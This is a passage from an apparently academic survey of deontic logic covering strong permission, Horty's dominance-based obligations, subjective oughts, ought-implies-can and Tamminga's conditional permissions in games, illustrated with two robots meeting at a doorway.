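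This is efficient relative to the size of the model, but the model can be very large because it lists every combination of actions in every state. Ten robots with two actions each produce at least 1,024 transitions per state, and twenty produce more than a million.

Shi's permissions also apply to one step at a time. Shi leaves permissions that depend on earlier actions to future work. For example, a child who may eat one ice cream a day may have one in the afternoon only if they didn't have one in the morning. The model also takes the set of permitted actions as given, whereas John Horty's logic of obligation derives it from how good the outcomes are.

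### Obligation as the weakest permission

In standard deontic logic, permission and obligation are duals, so something is obligatory exactly when its opposite is not permitted. Anglberger and colleagues argue that this duality fails for strong permission and propose a different account of obligation to go with it.

They distinguish a type of action, such as boarding a plane, from its *tokens*, the particular ways of doing it (through the front door or the back, early or late). A type is permitted if every token of it is acceptable under the rules. Doing a permitted type of action is therefore sufficient for acting acceptably, while doing an obligatory type is necessary, since no token outside it is acceptable. They also keep the usual assumption that whatever is obligatory is permitted, so an obligatory type must contain all the acceptable tokens and no others. They call this type the *weakest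 permission* because every other permitted type is a more specific case of it.

The main example is Peter Singer's passer-by, who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond. Suppose the passer-by is obliged to save the child, but also has a less specific permission to save the child or keep their own shoes dry. Under strong permission, every way of doing this is acceptable, including walking away with dry shoes, which violates the obligation. So if saving the child is obligatory, a less specific type of action cannot be strongly permitted.

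Under this account, an agent has at most one obligation, not counting different descriptions of the same type of action. This resolves the obligation version of Ross's paradox, in which an obligation to save the child implies an obligation to save the child or keep one's shoes dry. Saving the child or keeping one's shoes dry is a type that includes unacceptable tokens, so it is neither permitted nor obligatory.

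Duality fails in both directions. The passer-by has no obligation to take off their shoes, but keeping them on is not permitted either, because one way of keeping them on is to walk away from the pond.

The example for the other direction is a driver on a German motorway without a speed limit, whose car cannot go faster than 90 km/h. If his only obligation is to drive, then driving at 90 or below is obligatory, because he has no other way to drive. Driving faster is also permitted, since he has no way of doing so and therefore no unacceptable way. Something can be obligatory while its opposite is permitted only when the opposite is impossible for the agent, because a permitted type has to be a special case of the obligatory one. The failure in the shoe example is much more common.

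A drawback of the account is that it makes the statement "you ought to save the child" strictly false in the pond example. Anglberger and colleagues acknowledge that some ways of saving the child are unacceptable, such as sacrificing another child to do it, so the passer-by is obliged to save the child in a way that meets every other moral requirement. Most everyday obligations seem to be simpler than this. They state one requirement among many, and people don't expect them to describe everything an acceptable action must involve.

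### "Play any rational strategy"

The account is more convincing for advice about games. A theory of rational play typically divides a player's strategies into rational and irrational ones and recommends the rational ones. If there are several, the player cannot be obliged to play all of them, since they exclude one another, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one to another. Anglberger and colleagues conclude that each rational strategy is permitted and that the only obligation is to play one of them, so the obligatory type is the disjunction of all the rational strategies.

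If the only requirement is to avoid strictly dominated actions, each robot at the doorway is permitted to go and also permitted to wait. Its only obligation is to do one or the other, which it cannot fail to do. This is a correct account of strict dominance, which rules out neither action here.

Dong works through a game with more options. Ann and Bob each pick a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closer to two thirds of the average wins a prize, which they split if they tie. Suppose Bob picks 100. Ann wins with any lower number and ties with 100, so every number below 100 is a *best response*, meaning no other choice would give her a better result against Bob's. She may therefore pick any number below 100, and she may also pick any even number below 100, since these are all best responses. Picking a number above 50 is not permitted as a type of action, because that type includes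 100. But picking 50 or less is not obligatory, because 75 would also win. So duality fails here as well.

Van Benthem's logic has the same strong permission but treats every necessary condition of acting acceptably as obligatory. Ann ought to pick a number below 100, so she also ought to do whatever this implies, such as picking a number. But picking a number is not permitted in the strong sense, because it includes picking 100, which is not acceptable. It sounds strange to say that she ought to do something she is not permitted to do.

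Dong shows that adding the principle that obligation implies permission to van Benthem's logic would make things worse, because Ann could then do anything. In that logic, the completely unspecific type, which includes every action, is obligatory. If it were also permitted, every special case of it would be too. One therefore has to give up either the principle or the many separate obligations. Giving up the principle seems preferable for ordinary rules, which impose many separate obligations. The decision hardly affects the advice about Ann's choice, because both logics permit her the same numbers.

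In some games, what is permitted depends on what the player actually does. Anglberger and colleagues describe a game of Matching Pennies between twins, in which Ann wins if the coins differ. If she chooses tails, that is strong evidence that Bob will too, so she ought to have chosen heads. If she chooses heads, she ought to have chosen tails for the same reason. The doorway game would have the same structure if both robots ran the same program and always made the same choice. If both went, each ought to have waited, and vice versa. The logic can represent this by assigning different permissions to different tokens, but whatever the robots did would still be impermissible.

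### Objections to strong permission

The most common objection is that strong permission covers too much. In Sven Ove Hansson's example of the vegetarian's free lunch, ordering a vegetarian lunch is the same as ordering it and paying or ordering it and not paying. If ordering it is permitted, free choice implies that both options are, so the customer may leave without paying. The same argument works for any permitted action and anything that could accompany it. In an example from Dignum and colleagues, permission to fire a gun implies permission to fire it while aiming at the president. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) calls the general problem "permission explosion" and considers a guarded version of the free choice principle.

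Dignum and colleagues accept the inference but change what it applies to. They define an action as permitted if performing it never leads to a violation, and add an operator, "only", for performing an action and nothing else. Permission to only fire a gun still implies permission to both only fire it and only aim at the president, but nobody can do both, so the implied permission is harmless. Taken literally, the operator is too restrictive, because permission to only open a window would not cover opening it while whistling. The modeller therefore has to leave whistling out of the list of events.

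Anglberger and colleagues reply that a strong permission must describe precisely what it permits. If not paying is forbidden, then the permission was for ordering lunch and paying for it, and if the rules said otherwise, they need revising. They also suggest reading permissions as having unstated exceptions. Permission to give away part of your salary, for example, does not cover giving it away and stealing the same amount from a neighbour. Dong develops this idea by weakening the underlying logic, so that a permission extends to more specific actions only under certain conditions. The difficulty is to block the inference that you may order lunch without paying, while keeping the inferences that made free choice attractive.

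These replies work well when someone can list all the relevant actions. In a finite game form, the modeller has already listed them, and a strong permission is just a statement about which ones are permitted. Everyday permissions rarely come with such a list, and hardly any would be true if they had to cover every way of performing the action. For example, "You may board the plane" does not cover boarding with a stolen ticket.

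The second objection is that strong permission makes impossible actions permissible. Anglberger and colleagues consider this harmless, since nobody can perform such an action and it is never obligatory. This seems right for a single agent whose actions have guaranteed effects, but it is less convincing for Shi's strong permission to ensure, because a result can be possible even though no agent can ensure it alone. The robot that may only wait has a strong permission to ensure that it passes, but this does not mean that it may try to pass. One safeguard is to require the weak permission to ensure as well, which guarantees that at least one permitted action has the stated effect.

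Under the strong definition, an action can also be neither permitted nor forbidden, if some ways of performing it are acceptable and others are not. Dignum and colleagues count this as an advantage, and it describes firing a gun fairly well. But an agent who learns that an action is not strongly permitted still does not know whether to avoid it altogether.

Permissions are also relative to a set of rules, as the factory example shows. The city permits every amount that ensures the survival of the fish, including 20 grams, while the contract requires at least 30. If "permitted" means permitted by the city, there is no conflict, but the factory cannot infer that the other party to the contract would accept its dumping 20 grams. If "permitted" means permitted by all the rules that apply to the factory, the city's statement is false, and the true statement is that the factory may dump any amount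 from 30 to 40 grams.

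## Permission when other agents' choices are unknown

John Horty first published his theory of what agents ought to do in 1996 and expanded it in *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001). In this theory, the values of the histories in a STIT model determine which actions are permitted. The agent has to choose before it knows what the other agents are choosing.

### What ought to be and what an agent ought to do

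"A man ought to visit his mother" looks equivalent to "it ought to be the case that he visits her." As Bartha (2002) explains in a review of *Agency and Deontic Logic*, most deontic logicians after von Wright analysed the first as the second, partly because they already had a clear account of what ought to be the case, in terms of the best possible worlds.

Horty's gambling example shows that "it ought to be that the agent does something" is not equivalent to "the agent ought to do it". An agent can bet its $5 on a coin toss. It ends up with $10 if it wins, nothing if it loses, and its original $5 if it declines to bet. The best history is the one in which it gambles and wins, so it ought to be that the agent gambles. Yet most people would say that the agent has no obligation to gamble. Bartha adds that the ought-to-be conclusion follows whatever the odds, even if the coin favoured the agent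 only once in a million tosses.

The argument fails because the agent can choose to gamble but cannot ensure that it wins, so it cannot choose the best history. Rephrasing the claim as "it ought to be that the agent sees to it that it gambles" does not help, because in the best history the agent does see to it that it gambles.

### Comparing actions by dominance

Horty therefore compares actions rather than histories. Each history has a number for its value, which is the same for all agents. The definitions, for the case where agent i has finitely many actions, are as follows:

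- Action K′ is *at least as good as* K if, for every joint action S of the other agents, the worst history that K′ and S allow is at least as good as the best history that K and S allow.
- K′ *dominates* K if K′ is at least as good as K, but K is not at least as good as K′.
- K is *permitted* if no available action dominates it.
- Agent i *ought to see to it that φ*, written ⊙[i stit]φ, if every permitted action ensures φ.

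If everyone's actions together always determine a single history, this is weak dominance, applied to the common value instead of the agent's own payoff.

Suppose another agent decides which way the gambler's coin lands. Gambling is better than declining if the coin shows heads (10 rather than 5) but worse if it shows tails (0 rather than 5). Neither action dominates the other, so both are permitted and neither is obligatory.

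Horty's basic theory accounts only for other agents' choices, and a real coin toss is nobody's choice. This doesn't affect the original gamble, but it can affect others. Suppose that gambling yields 10 on heads and 5 on tails, while declining yields 8 on heads and 3 on tails. Gambling is better by 2 either way, so it dominates declining if another agent places the coin. If the coin is tossed, the theory has no S that separates heads from tails. The worst result of gambling (5) is then compared with the best result of declining (8), so gambling does not dominate. Horty acknowledged that he had left out chance and the later choices of other agents. The obvious repair is to treat the toss as another agent's choice, which works as long as the coin is tossed whether or not the agent gambles.

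The definition of obligation also has to change if there are infinitely many actions. *Utilitarian Deontic Logic and a Sequel* (Murakami 2007) gives an example in which an agent picks any natural number n and produces a history of value n. Every choice is dominated by a higher number, so no action is permitted. Under Horty's general definition, the agent still has obligations. An agent ought to see to it that φ if every action that does not ensure φ is dominated by one that does, and every action at least as good as that dominating action also ensures φ. The agent therefore ought to pick a number greater than 2, but it has no obligation to pick an even number, because every even number is dominated by a higher odd one.

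### Two permitted actions and a collision

To apply the theory to the doorway game, we need one value for each outcome. Adding the two robots' payoffs gives this table:

| | j: Go | j: Wait |
|---|---|---|
| **i: Go** | 0 | 4 |
| **i: Wait** | 4 | 2 |

Going is better for i than waiting if j waits (4 rather than 2), but worse if j goes (0 rather than 4). Neither action dominates the other, so either action is permitted for i, and the same is true of j. If both go, they collide, which is the worst outcome in the table, although each acted permissibly.

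In *Group Oughts*, a chapter of his 2001 book, Horty extends the definition of obligation from single agents to groups. The two robots together have four joint actions and no other agent's choice to consider. The two joint actions with a value of 4 dominate the others, so the pair ought to see to it that exactly one robot passes, and the robots may not collide or both stand still.

This obligation does not specify what either robot should do. Robot i goes in one of the two best joint actions and waits in the other, so even if it is determined to do its part, it has no reason to prefer going to waiting. The pair can violate its joint obligation without either robot violating its individual obligation.

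### Judging an action by what the others actually do

Under what Horty calls the orthodox version of act utilitarianism, an action is right if no alternative would have had a better result, given what the other agents actually did. The only right action for i is therefore to wait if j goes and to go if j waits.

| What happens | Total value | Each robot's action, by dominance | Each robot's action, on the orthodox view | The pair's joint action |
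|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both go | 0 | permitted | wrong | wrong |
| One goes, one waits | 4 | permitted | right | right |
| Both wait | 2 | permitted | wrong | wrong |

Under the orthodox view, both robots act wrongly if they collide, as many people would expect. They also both act wrongly if they both wait, since either could have raised the total from 2 to 4 by going, although they would have collided if both had gone. Neither robot could have used this view to decide what to do, because its verdict depends on a choice the other was making at the same moment. A defender can reply that the orthodox view is a standard for judging actions afterwards, not a method of choosing. The dominance view is better suited to choosing, since a robot needs only the table to apply it.

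Bartha reports Horty's proof that, on the orthodox view, if a group makes the best joint choice, each member acts rightly. If a member could improve the result by switching alone, the joint choice would not be the best. The converse is false. Suppose that two robots carrying a crate have to take the same corridor. The value is 10 if both take the short one, 6 if both take the long one, and 0 if they try to take different ones. If both take the long corridor, each acts rightly, because switching alone would reduce the value from 6 to 0, but together they should have taken the short one.

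### Conditional oughts

Horty discusses the orthodox view in the same chapter as conditional oughts, to which it is closely related. To find what i ought to do on the supposition that ψ, we discard the histories where ψ is false and compare i's actions in those that remain. For example, i ought to wait on the supposition that j goes, and ought to go on the supposition that j waits. Standard deontic logic could not express the first of these claims satisfactorily. Under the orthodox view, we in effect always suppose that the others do what they are actually doing.

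Conditional oughts can be used in what decision theorists call the *sure-thing* argument. If i ought to do something on the supposition that ψ is true, and also on the supposition that ψ is false, it seems that i ought to do it without any supposition. The argument is sound if the other agents' choices determine whether ψ is true and the same single action is required either way, because that action then dominates every alternative in both cases and therefore overall.

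The argument can fail if different actions are required in the two cases. Suppose another agent secretly chooses which side of a coin is up, and i may bet on heads, bet on tails or refrain. A correct bet is worth 10, a wrong one 0, and refraining 5. If the coin shows heads, i ought to bet on heads, and if it shows tails, i ought to bet on tails, so in each case i ought to bet. But i has no unconditional obligation to bet, because neither bet dominates refraining.

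It can also fail if the agent's own action affects whether ψ is true. A student might argue that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass her exam or fail it, so she ought not to study. She overlooks the possibility that she will pass only if she studies.

### Dominance often rules out nothing

The theory permits every action in the doorway, gamble and bet examples. Because it so often permits everything, it gives little guidance. One reply is that it is meant as a minimum. Any stronger theory that respects dominance will keep all of its obligations and add others.

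In the doorway example, one such addition is *maximin*, a cautious rule that selects the action whose worst result is least bad. Waiting guarantees at least 2 and going guarantees only 0, so both robots must wait, and neither gets through. Weighing j's two actions by their probabilities gives the same result if they are equally likely, since waiting is then worth 3 on average and going is worth 2. Going is better only if the probability that j goes is below 1/3. Both rules prevent the collision, but two robots that follow the same rule obtain only half of the best total.

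A more serious weakness is that dominance takes into account actions the other agents ought not to take. Suppose j has no reason to pass, so passing is worth 0 to it. The total when j passes then falls from 4 to 1, and waiting dominates going for j. So j ought to wait, and if it does, i should go. But i is still permitted to wait, because waiting is better if j goes (1 rather than 0). Game theorists usually handle such cases by deleting dominated actions and comparing the rest again. This is reasonable if i can rely on j to do what it ought, but the basic theory does not assume that i can.

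### One value for everyone

Horty's theory is openly utilitarian, and Bartha considers this its main limitation. If each history has a single value for all agents, the theory cannot represent a conflict between what is good for one agent and what is good for everyone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the total payoff is 4 if both players cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does. Cooperating therefore dominates defecting, so the dilemma disappears and both players ought to cooperate.

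Adding payoffs also requires a common unit. Changing i's payoff from 3 to 300 leaves the doorway game strategically the same, but the total when i goes through rises to 301, so the pair would be obliged to let i through.

The gambling example seems to rely on the agent's point of view. Bartha points out that the bookmaker loses whatever the gambler wins, so if the bookmaker's losses count equally, all the outcomes are equally good. Winning the bet is then no longer best, and the example fails. He suggests replacing it with a decision about whether to allow research that might bring everyone cheap energy but might also cause a nuclear disaster. Again, nobody can choose the best history, but now that history is best for everyone, so the argument against equating the two kinds of "ought" still holds.

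Bartha's remedy is to let the ranking of histories vary between agents or groups. Later theories do the same to judge an action by the interests of a chosen group. Murakami reports that the same axioms are complete whether values are common to all agents or relative to each, even if the only values are 0 and 1. The choice of whose values count therefore strongly affects which obligations hold in a particular game, but not which inferences about obligation are valid.

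### Not knowing which action is best

An agent can also be uncertain about facts that are already settled. John Horty and Eric Pacuit devised three puzzles about this, which Broersen and Ramírez Abarca (2018) set out in *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types*. In each, a coin has already landed but the agent cannot see it. A correct bet wins €10 and a wrong one wins nothing.

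- The agent may bet on heads, bet on tails or refrain, which pays €5. Whichever side is up, one of the bets is the best action. The agent therefore knows that it ought to gamble, although gambling could leave it with nothing.
- The agent may bet on heads or refrain, and refraining also pays €10. Refraining seems clearly right. But if the coin shows heads, both actions pay the same and both are permitted, so the agent does not know that it ought to refrain.
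- The agent must bet on heads or on tails. It knows that it ought to win, but it has no way of knowingly winning.

This problem arises because Horty's original theory compares actions only at the actual moment, where the coin's position is fixed. Horty and Pacuit responded by adding *action types*, such as "betting on heads", which an agent can recognise as the same action in situations that it cannot tell apart. Broersen and Ramírez Abarca object that action types place awkward restrictions on the models. One is that situations the agent cannot tell apart must offer the same action types, and the logic has no formula for this requirement because its language has no terms for types.

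They keep Horty's definition as an *objective* ought and add a *subjective* one. For the subjective ought, one action is at least as good as another only if it is at least as good in every situation the agent cannot rule out. In the first puzzle, betting on heads yields 10 or 0, betting on tails yields 0 or 10, and refraining yields 5 either way. None of these dominates another, so the agent has no subjective obligation to gamble. In the second puzzle, refraining yields 10 either way and dominates betting, so the agent subjectively ought to refrain and knows this. In the third puzzle, neither bet dominates the other, so the agent has no subjective obligation to win.

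Neither kind of "ought" implies the other. In the first puzzle, the agent objectively ought to gamble but has no subjective obligation to. In the second, the agent subjectively ought to refrain, even when the coin shows heads and the agent has no objective obligation to refrain. The subjective comparison gives the same results as if another agent were choosing the side of the coin at that moment, so the solution treats an unknown fact as Horty already treated an unknown choice.

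The distinction matters for blame. In *Logics of Responsibility* (2023), Ramírez Abarca counts an agent as blameworthy only if it has failed to comply with an obligation. An agent that refrains in the first puzzle fails to do what it objectively ought to do, but blaming it for not guessing correctly would be harsh.

### Expected value and the Miners' Puzzle

Subjective dominance still permits too much in some cases. In the Miners' Puzzle, ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, A or B, and nobody knows which. Flood water is rising, and there are enough sandbags to block only one shaft. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten miners, and blocking the wrong one kills them all. If nobody blocks either shaft, both half fill with water and one miner dies.

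| Action | Miners saved if in A | Miners saved if in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Most people think that we should block neither shaft. But no action dominates another, so dominance reasoning permits blocking A, blocking B, or blocking neither. The sure-thing argument gives an even worse answer. It concludes that we ought to block a shaft, because we ought to do so if the miners are in A and also if they are in B.

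*From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale 2026) introduces a Deontic Action Model Logic that replaces dominance with expected value. Each possible world has a number for its desirability. The logic simulates each available action by keeping only the worlds compatible with it, then averages the values of those the agent considers possible. The agent ought to perform an action if no alternative has a higher average. In the miners puzzle, there are six worlds at the start, one for each combination of a shaft and a number of miners saved (10, 9 or 0). Blocking A keeps the world where the miners are in A and ten survive, and the world where they are in B and none do. No action has a higher average than blocking neither shaft, so the agent ought to block neither.

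The average treats all worlds as equally likely, so it depends on how finely the modeller divides them. If the modeller split the case where the miners are in B into ten worlds, blocking B would average 100/11, or about 9.1, and would become obligatory. Cignarale plans to add explicit probabilities, which would avoid this.

The logic also has no operator for permission, which causes trouble when actions tie. If blocking neither shaft saved only four miners, blocking A and blocking B would tie for the highest average, at five each. The agent then ought to block A and ought to block B, although it has sandbags for only one. Cignarale accepts multiple obligations as a normal feature of deontic logics. It seems more natural to say, as Horty would about two equally good actions, that each is permitted and the agent ought to do one or the other.

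Cignarale writes obligations as Oᵢ(α | φ), read as "i ought to perform α under the assumption that φ". The formula requires φ to be true after the action, but it does not use φ to recalculate the average. In the original puzzle, blocking A still averages 5, so "we ought to block A, assuming that the miners are in A" is false. Getting the expected result requires first changing the model so that the agent knows where the miners are.

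Cignarale's second example concerns what one agent should tell another. A patient is allergic to a drug that nearly always works but is useless for people with the allergy. A second drug works 40% of the time for everyone. Alice, who chooses the drug, does not know about the allergy, but Bethany does. Given what Alice knows, the first drug has an average value of 50 and the second 40, so she ought to give the first. If Bethany told her, the averages would be 0 and 40, so Alice ought to give the second. Cignarale derives that Bethany ought to tell Alice, on the condition that Alice then knows about the allergy and ought to give the second drug.

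The result depends mainly on this condition. Before Alice has chosen, Bethany considers two worlds possible, with values of 0 and 40, and they average 20 whether or not she speaks. The calculation leaves out the fact that speaking makes Alice more likely to choose the right drug. Cignarale also leaves simultaneous actions out of the logic, so the logic cannot yet represent the doorway game directly.

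### Ought implies can

The puzzle about winning the bet relied on the principle that an agent can do whatever it ought to do. *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (Van Berkel and Lyon 2026, written for a 2020 conference) distinguishes ten readings of this principle and shows which of them imply others. One of the weakest requires only that an agent's obligations be consistent. Stronger ones require that the obligatory result be possible, that the agent be able to ensure it, or that the agent be able to ensure either it or its opposite.

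In Horty's logic, if i ought to see to it that φ, then i is able to ensure φ. This is because every permitted action then ensures φ, and at least one action is always permitted when there are finitely many. Neither robot alone can ensure that exactly one passes, so neither has an obligation to see to it, although the two together can ensure it and do have that obligation.

The ability reading allows empty obligations. For example, each robot ought to see to it that at most one robot passes, which is true whatever they do. Van Berkel and Lyon exclude such cases by also requiring that the result could have failed to occur. The reading that requires control over both the result and its opposite seems too strong, because under it no rule could oblige robot i to avoid a collision. Robot i can ensure that there is no collision but cannot ensure that there is one, because j might wait.

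## Permission given what others do and whose interests count

Horty's theory gives each outcome a single value for all agents. Kooi and Tamminga (2008), in *Moral conflicts between groups of agents*, relaxed this by attaching to each obligation an *interest group*, the agents whose preferences determine how good an action is. They need not be the agents who act. Horty's theory also compares an agent's actions against everything the others might do. Tamminga (2010), in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-agent Deontic Logic*, relaxed this by adding a supposition about what some other group does, which gives a *conditional permission*: "if group H were to do β, then, in group F's interest, group G may do α."

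All three groups can be different. For example, if the anaesthetist puts the patient under, then, in the patient's interest, the surgeon may operate. G and F can also consist of the same agent, as in "if j waits, then, in i's own interest, i may go." The only restriction is that G and H share no members.

### From preferences to permissions

Tamminga's models resemble STIT models with a single moment, but they also give every group its own ranking of the possible worlds, with ties allowed. The logic does not specify how a group's ranking depends on its members' rankings. In earlier work, Kooi and Tamminga averaged the members' payoffs, and the examples below do the same.

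Two definitions turn rankings of worlds into comparisons of actions:

- *Absolute dominance*: G's action K is at least as good for F as K′ if, for every joint action of the agents outside G, every world that K leaves possible is at least as good for F as every world that K′ leaves possible.
- *Conditional dominance*: the comparison is the same, except that H's action is fixed and only the agents outside both G and H can vary theirs.

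An action is *permitted* in F's interest if it is at least as good for F as every alternative. A later version of the logic also defines an action as *obligatory* if it is at least as good as every alternative and no alternative is at least as good as it. An obligatory action is therefore the only permitted one.

This standard is stricter than Horty's, which permits any action that no other action dominates. If each of two actions is better in different circumstances, Horty's standard permits both and this one permits neither. An agent may then have no permitted action, although it still has to do something. "Not permitted" must therefore mean only that an action is not guaranteed to be at least as good as the alternatives, not that it is forbidden.

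### The doorway, judged by different interests

The table lists what i may do in the doorway game. The robots' average payoff is 0 if they collide, 2 if one passes and 1 if both wait.

| Interest group | With no supposition | If j goes | If j waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot i | nothing is permitted | i ought to wait | i ought to go |
| Robot j | i ought to wait | i ought to wait | i may do either |
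| Both robots | nothing is permitted | i ought to wait | i ought to go |

In j's interest, i ought to wait. If j goes, i's waiting gives j 3 instead of 0, and if j waits, i's choice makes no difference to j. By symmetry, j ought to wait in i's interest. If both robots acted only in the other's interest, neither would get through the door.

When only i's interest counts, neither going nor waiting is permitted outright, because going is better if j waits and waiting is better if j goes. In general, an action is permitted outright exactly when it is permitted under every supposition about what the others do. This equivalence depends on the strict standard. It fails on Horty's account, where i is permitted to go outright but not on the supposition that j goes.

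Obligations do not carry over in the same way. In j's interest, i ought to wait, but if j waits, i may either wait or go, because the two are then equally good.

### Why conditional obligations do not simply detach

Logicians use the term *factual detachment* for dropping the supposition from a conditional obligation once the supposition turns out to be true, and this inference is invalid here. Even if j is waiting, and i ought to go if j waits, it does not follow that i ought to go. The unconditional obligation would require going to be at least as good as waiting whatever j does, and going is worse if j goes.

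*Deontic detachment* drops the supposition when the other agent ought to make it true. The doorway game provides a counterexample in which every statement concerns i's interest:

1. In i's interest, j ought to wait.
2. If j waits, then, in i's interest, i ought to go.
3. But it is false that, in i's interest, i ought to go.

The third statement is correct because j might go anyway, and then i would do better to wait. Robot j has no particular reason to serve i's interest, so i would be unwise to rely on the first statement.

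The inference also fails when both robots act in the pair's interest. Suppose again that j gains nothing by passing. Then j ought to wait, and if j waits, i ought to go, but i still has no unconditional obligation to go. This failure is harder to defend, because an agent that trusts the other to do what it ought to do would reasonably go. Stating explicitly the supposition that j waits at least shows where i needs that trust.

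### Nash equilibrium as a set of permissions

To state facts about games in this logic, Tamminga converts a strategic game into a model. The model's possible worlds are the game's outcomes, and a group's joint action corresponds to the set of outcomes that can follow it. Each agent keeps its preferences from the game. Strategic games do not include preferences for groups of two or more agents, so the conversion makes those groups indifferent between all outcomes.

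Tamminga proves that an outcome is a Nash equilibrium exactly when each agent's action is permitted in its own interest, given the actions of all the others. Writing the acting agent as a subscript and the interest group as a superscript, the condition for n agents is

P₁¹(a₁ | a₋₁) ∧ … ∧ Pₙⁿ(aₙ | a₋ₙ),

where aᵢ is i's action in that outcome and a₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's. The proof takes four steps:

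1. Pick an outcome and an agent i, and suppose that all the other agents do their part in that outcome.
2. Nobody except i now has a choice left, so each of i's actions leads to exactly one outcome.
3. Conditional dominance therefore compares single outcomes. Agent i's action is permitted exactly when no other action would give i an outcome it prefers.
4. An outcome is a Nash equilibrium when this holds for every agent, which is exactly when all the permissions hold.

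The outcome in which i goes and j waits passes the test, because i may go if j waits and j may wait if i goes. The outcome in which both go and collide fails, because i may not go if j goes. The outcome in which both wait also fails, because each robot ought to go if the other waits.

The theorem does not depend on the strict standard of permission, since Horty's standard would give the same equilibria. Once everyone else's action is fixed, i's actions can be ranked from best to worst, so an undominated action is also at least as good as all the others.

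Conditional permission also removes an apparent conflict in the version of Matching Pennies with the third option, Edge. Choosing Edge is not permitted outright, because Heads is sometimes better and never worse. Given that the other player chooses Edge, it is permitted but not obligatory, because every action then yields −1. Replacing "permitted" with "obligatory" in the theorem would therefore pick out only the equilibria in which each agent would lose by switching, such as both doorway equilibria.

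The theorem covers only the actions listed in the game, so it leaves out the equilibrium in which each robot goes with probability 2/3. It also does not help the robots choose between the other two equilibria.

The same test applies to teams if we check that each team's joint action is permitted in the team's own interest, given what the other teams do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only mutual defection passes when each player is a separate team, while only mutual cooperation passes when both players form one team whose interest is their average payoff.

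### Do reasoned preferences determine what is right?

A best response is normally advice about how to get what one wants, so calling it a moral permission needs some justification. The first of Tamminga's two assumptions is that the preferences are *extrinsic*, meaning that they result from a reasoned judgement about which outcome is better, whereas *intrinsic* preferences are unreasoned likings. People often have obligations they do not feel like fulfilling, but it is harder to imagine someone who, after considering all the reasons, prefers not to do what they ought to do.

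It is still possible if, for example, the person has made a promise. The second assumption excludes such cases because it is a form of act consequentialism, on which the rightness of an action depends only on the value of its consequences.

In *Forbidding undesirable agreements*, Turrini, Grossi and colleagues (2013) discuss an example that challenges these assumptions. In Patricia Highsmith's novel *Strangers on a Train*, Guy wants to be rid of his wife and Bruno wants his father dead. Bruno proposes that they swap murders, so that neither killer has a motive the police could find. The table lists Guy's payoff first.

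| | Bruno does nothing | Bruno kills his own father | Bruno kills Guy's wife |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Guy does nothing** | 2, 2 | 2, 0 | 9, 1 |
| **Guy kills his own wife** | 0, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Guy kills Bruno's father** | 1, 9 | 1, 0 | 8, 8 |

In his own interest, each man ought to do nothing, because that is his best action whatever the other does. But in Bruno's interest, Guy ought to kill Bruno's father. In the interest of the pair, the two men ought to commit both murders, because that gives them an average of 8 and no other outcome gives them more than 5.

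One reply is that nobody who had considered all the reasons would prefer the murders. This may be true, but then people have already made the moral judgement in forming their preferences, and the logic merely repeats it. The payoffs in the table would also have to change, though they seem to describe what Guy and Bruno want quite well.

A better reply is that the table leaves out the victims, so the obligation to commit the murders is relative only to the interests of Guy and Bruno. We could add the wife and the father as agents with only one action each, so that their preferences count but they have no choice to make. The murders would then probably be the worst outcome in the interest of all four people.

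This reply explains the example, but the logic does not determine which interest group has moral authority. Even including everyone affected might not be enough, because the four-person average could still favour murder if the killers gained enough, and many people would object that the victims have a right not to be killed. It is safer to read these permissions as claims about whose interests an action serves, and to argue separately about when serving those interests makes the action right.

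Following Anderson and Kanger, Turrini and colleagues label certain outcomes as violations in advance, rather than deriving prohibitions from preferences. They then use the logic to find out which agreements lead to those outcomes, so an agreement can be forbidden however much its members prefer it. They treat an agreement as an exchange of favours, in which each member makes the choice that is best for some other member. One example is a cartel, whose members agree to keep prices high.

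### When obligations conflict

Two obligations conflict if it is impossible to fulfil both. The results on such conflicts concern obligations to bring about results and use Horty's looser standard. The two standards agree in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Kooi and Tamminga use as an illustration. With the payoffs given earlier (2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 3 and 0 if only one defects), the obligations are as follows:

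| Who acts | In player 1's interest | In player 2's interest | In the pair's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Player 2 | cooperate | defect | cooperate |
| Both together | 1 defects, 2 cooperates | 1 cooperates, 2 defects | both cooperate |

Each row contains a conflict, but no column does. The dilemma disappeared in Horty's theory because each outcome had a single value shared by everybody. With interest groups, it returns as a conflict between what player 1 ought to do in its own interest and what it ought to do in the interest of the pair.

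When one group acts in the interest of one group, its obligations cannot conflict. If the acting group ought to bring about each of two results, it ought to bring about both together, and it can do whatever it ought to do. With two acting groups or two groups whose interests count, conflict may be possible, depending on who belongs to the acting groups.

Groups with no members in common never have conflicting obligations, whatever interests they serve. Because agents' actions are independent, each group can perform one of its best actions whatever the other does. But fulfilling both obligations may not lead to a good result. If each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma does what it ought to do in its own interest, both receive a payoff of 1.

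When two acting groups share a member, their obligations can always conflict if their interest groups differ, because the shared member's best action for one interest group may not be best for the other. If the obligations serve the same interests, whether they can conflict depends on how the acting groups overlap. Tamminga and Hindriks (2019), in *The irreducibility of collective obligations*, prove that such obligations are never contradictory when one group is a subgroup of the other. Suppose the subgroup's part in one of the larger group's best joint actions is not among the subgroup's own best actions. Replacing it with a best action that dominates it cannot make the joint action worse, whatever anyone else does. So the larger group always has a best joint action in which the subgroup also takes one of its own best actions, which fulfils both obligations.

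Obligations can conflict if the groups overlap and neither contains the other. In Tamminga and Hindriks's example, a person is drowning far from the shore. Angela and Bob can save him by swimming out together. Bob and Charlotte can save him by taking a motorised dinghy, which only Charlotte can operate. Angela and Bob therefore ought to swim, while Bob and Charlotte ought not to. Bob cannot do his part in both rescues. The three together have to save the person, but they have no obligation to swim or not to swim.

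The conflict arises because each pair has exactly one joint action that guarantees a rescue whatever the third person does. If Angela and Bob can rely on Charlotte to start the dinghy, the rescue also succeeds when Bob joins her, so Angela and Bob are no longer obliged to swim and the conflict disappears. Bob's difficulty therefore comes more from not knowing who else will help than from having two incompatible duties.

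### Group plans and the case against reduction

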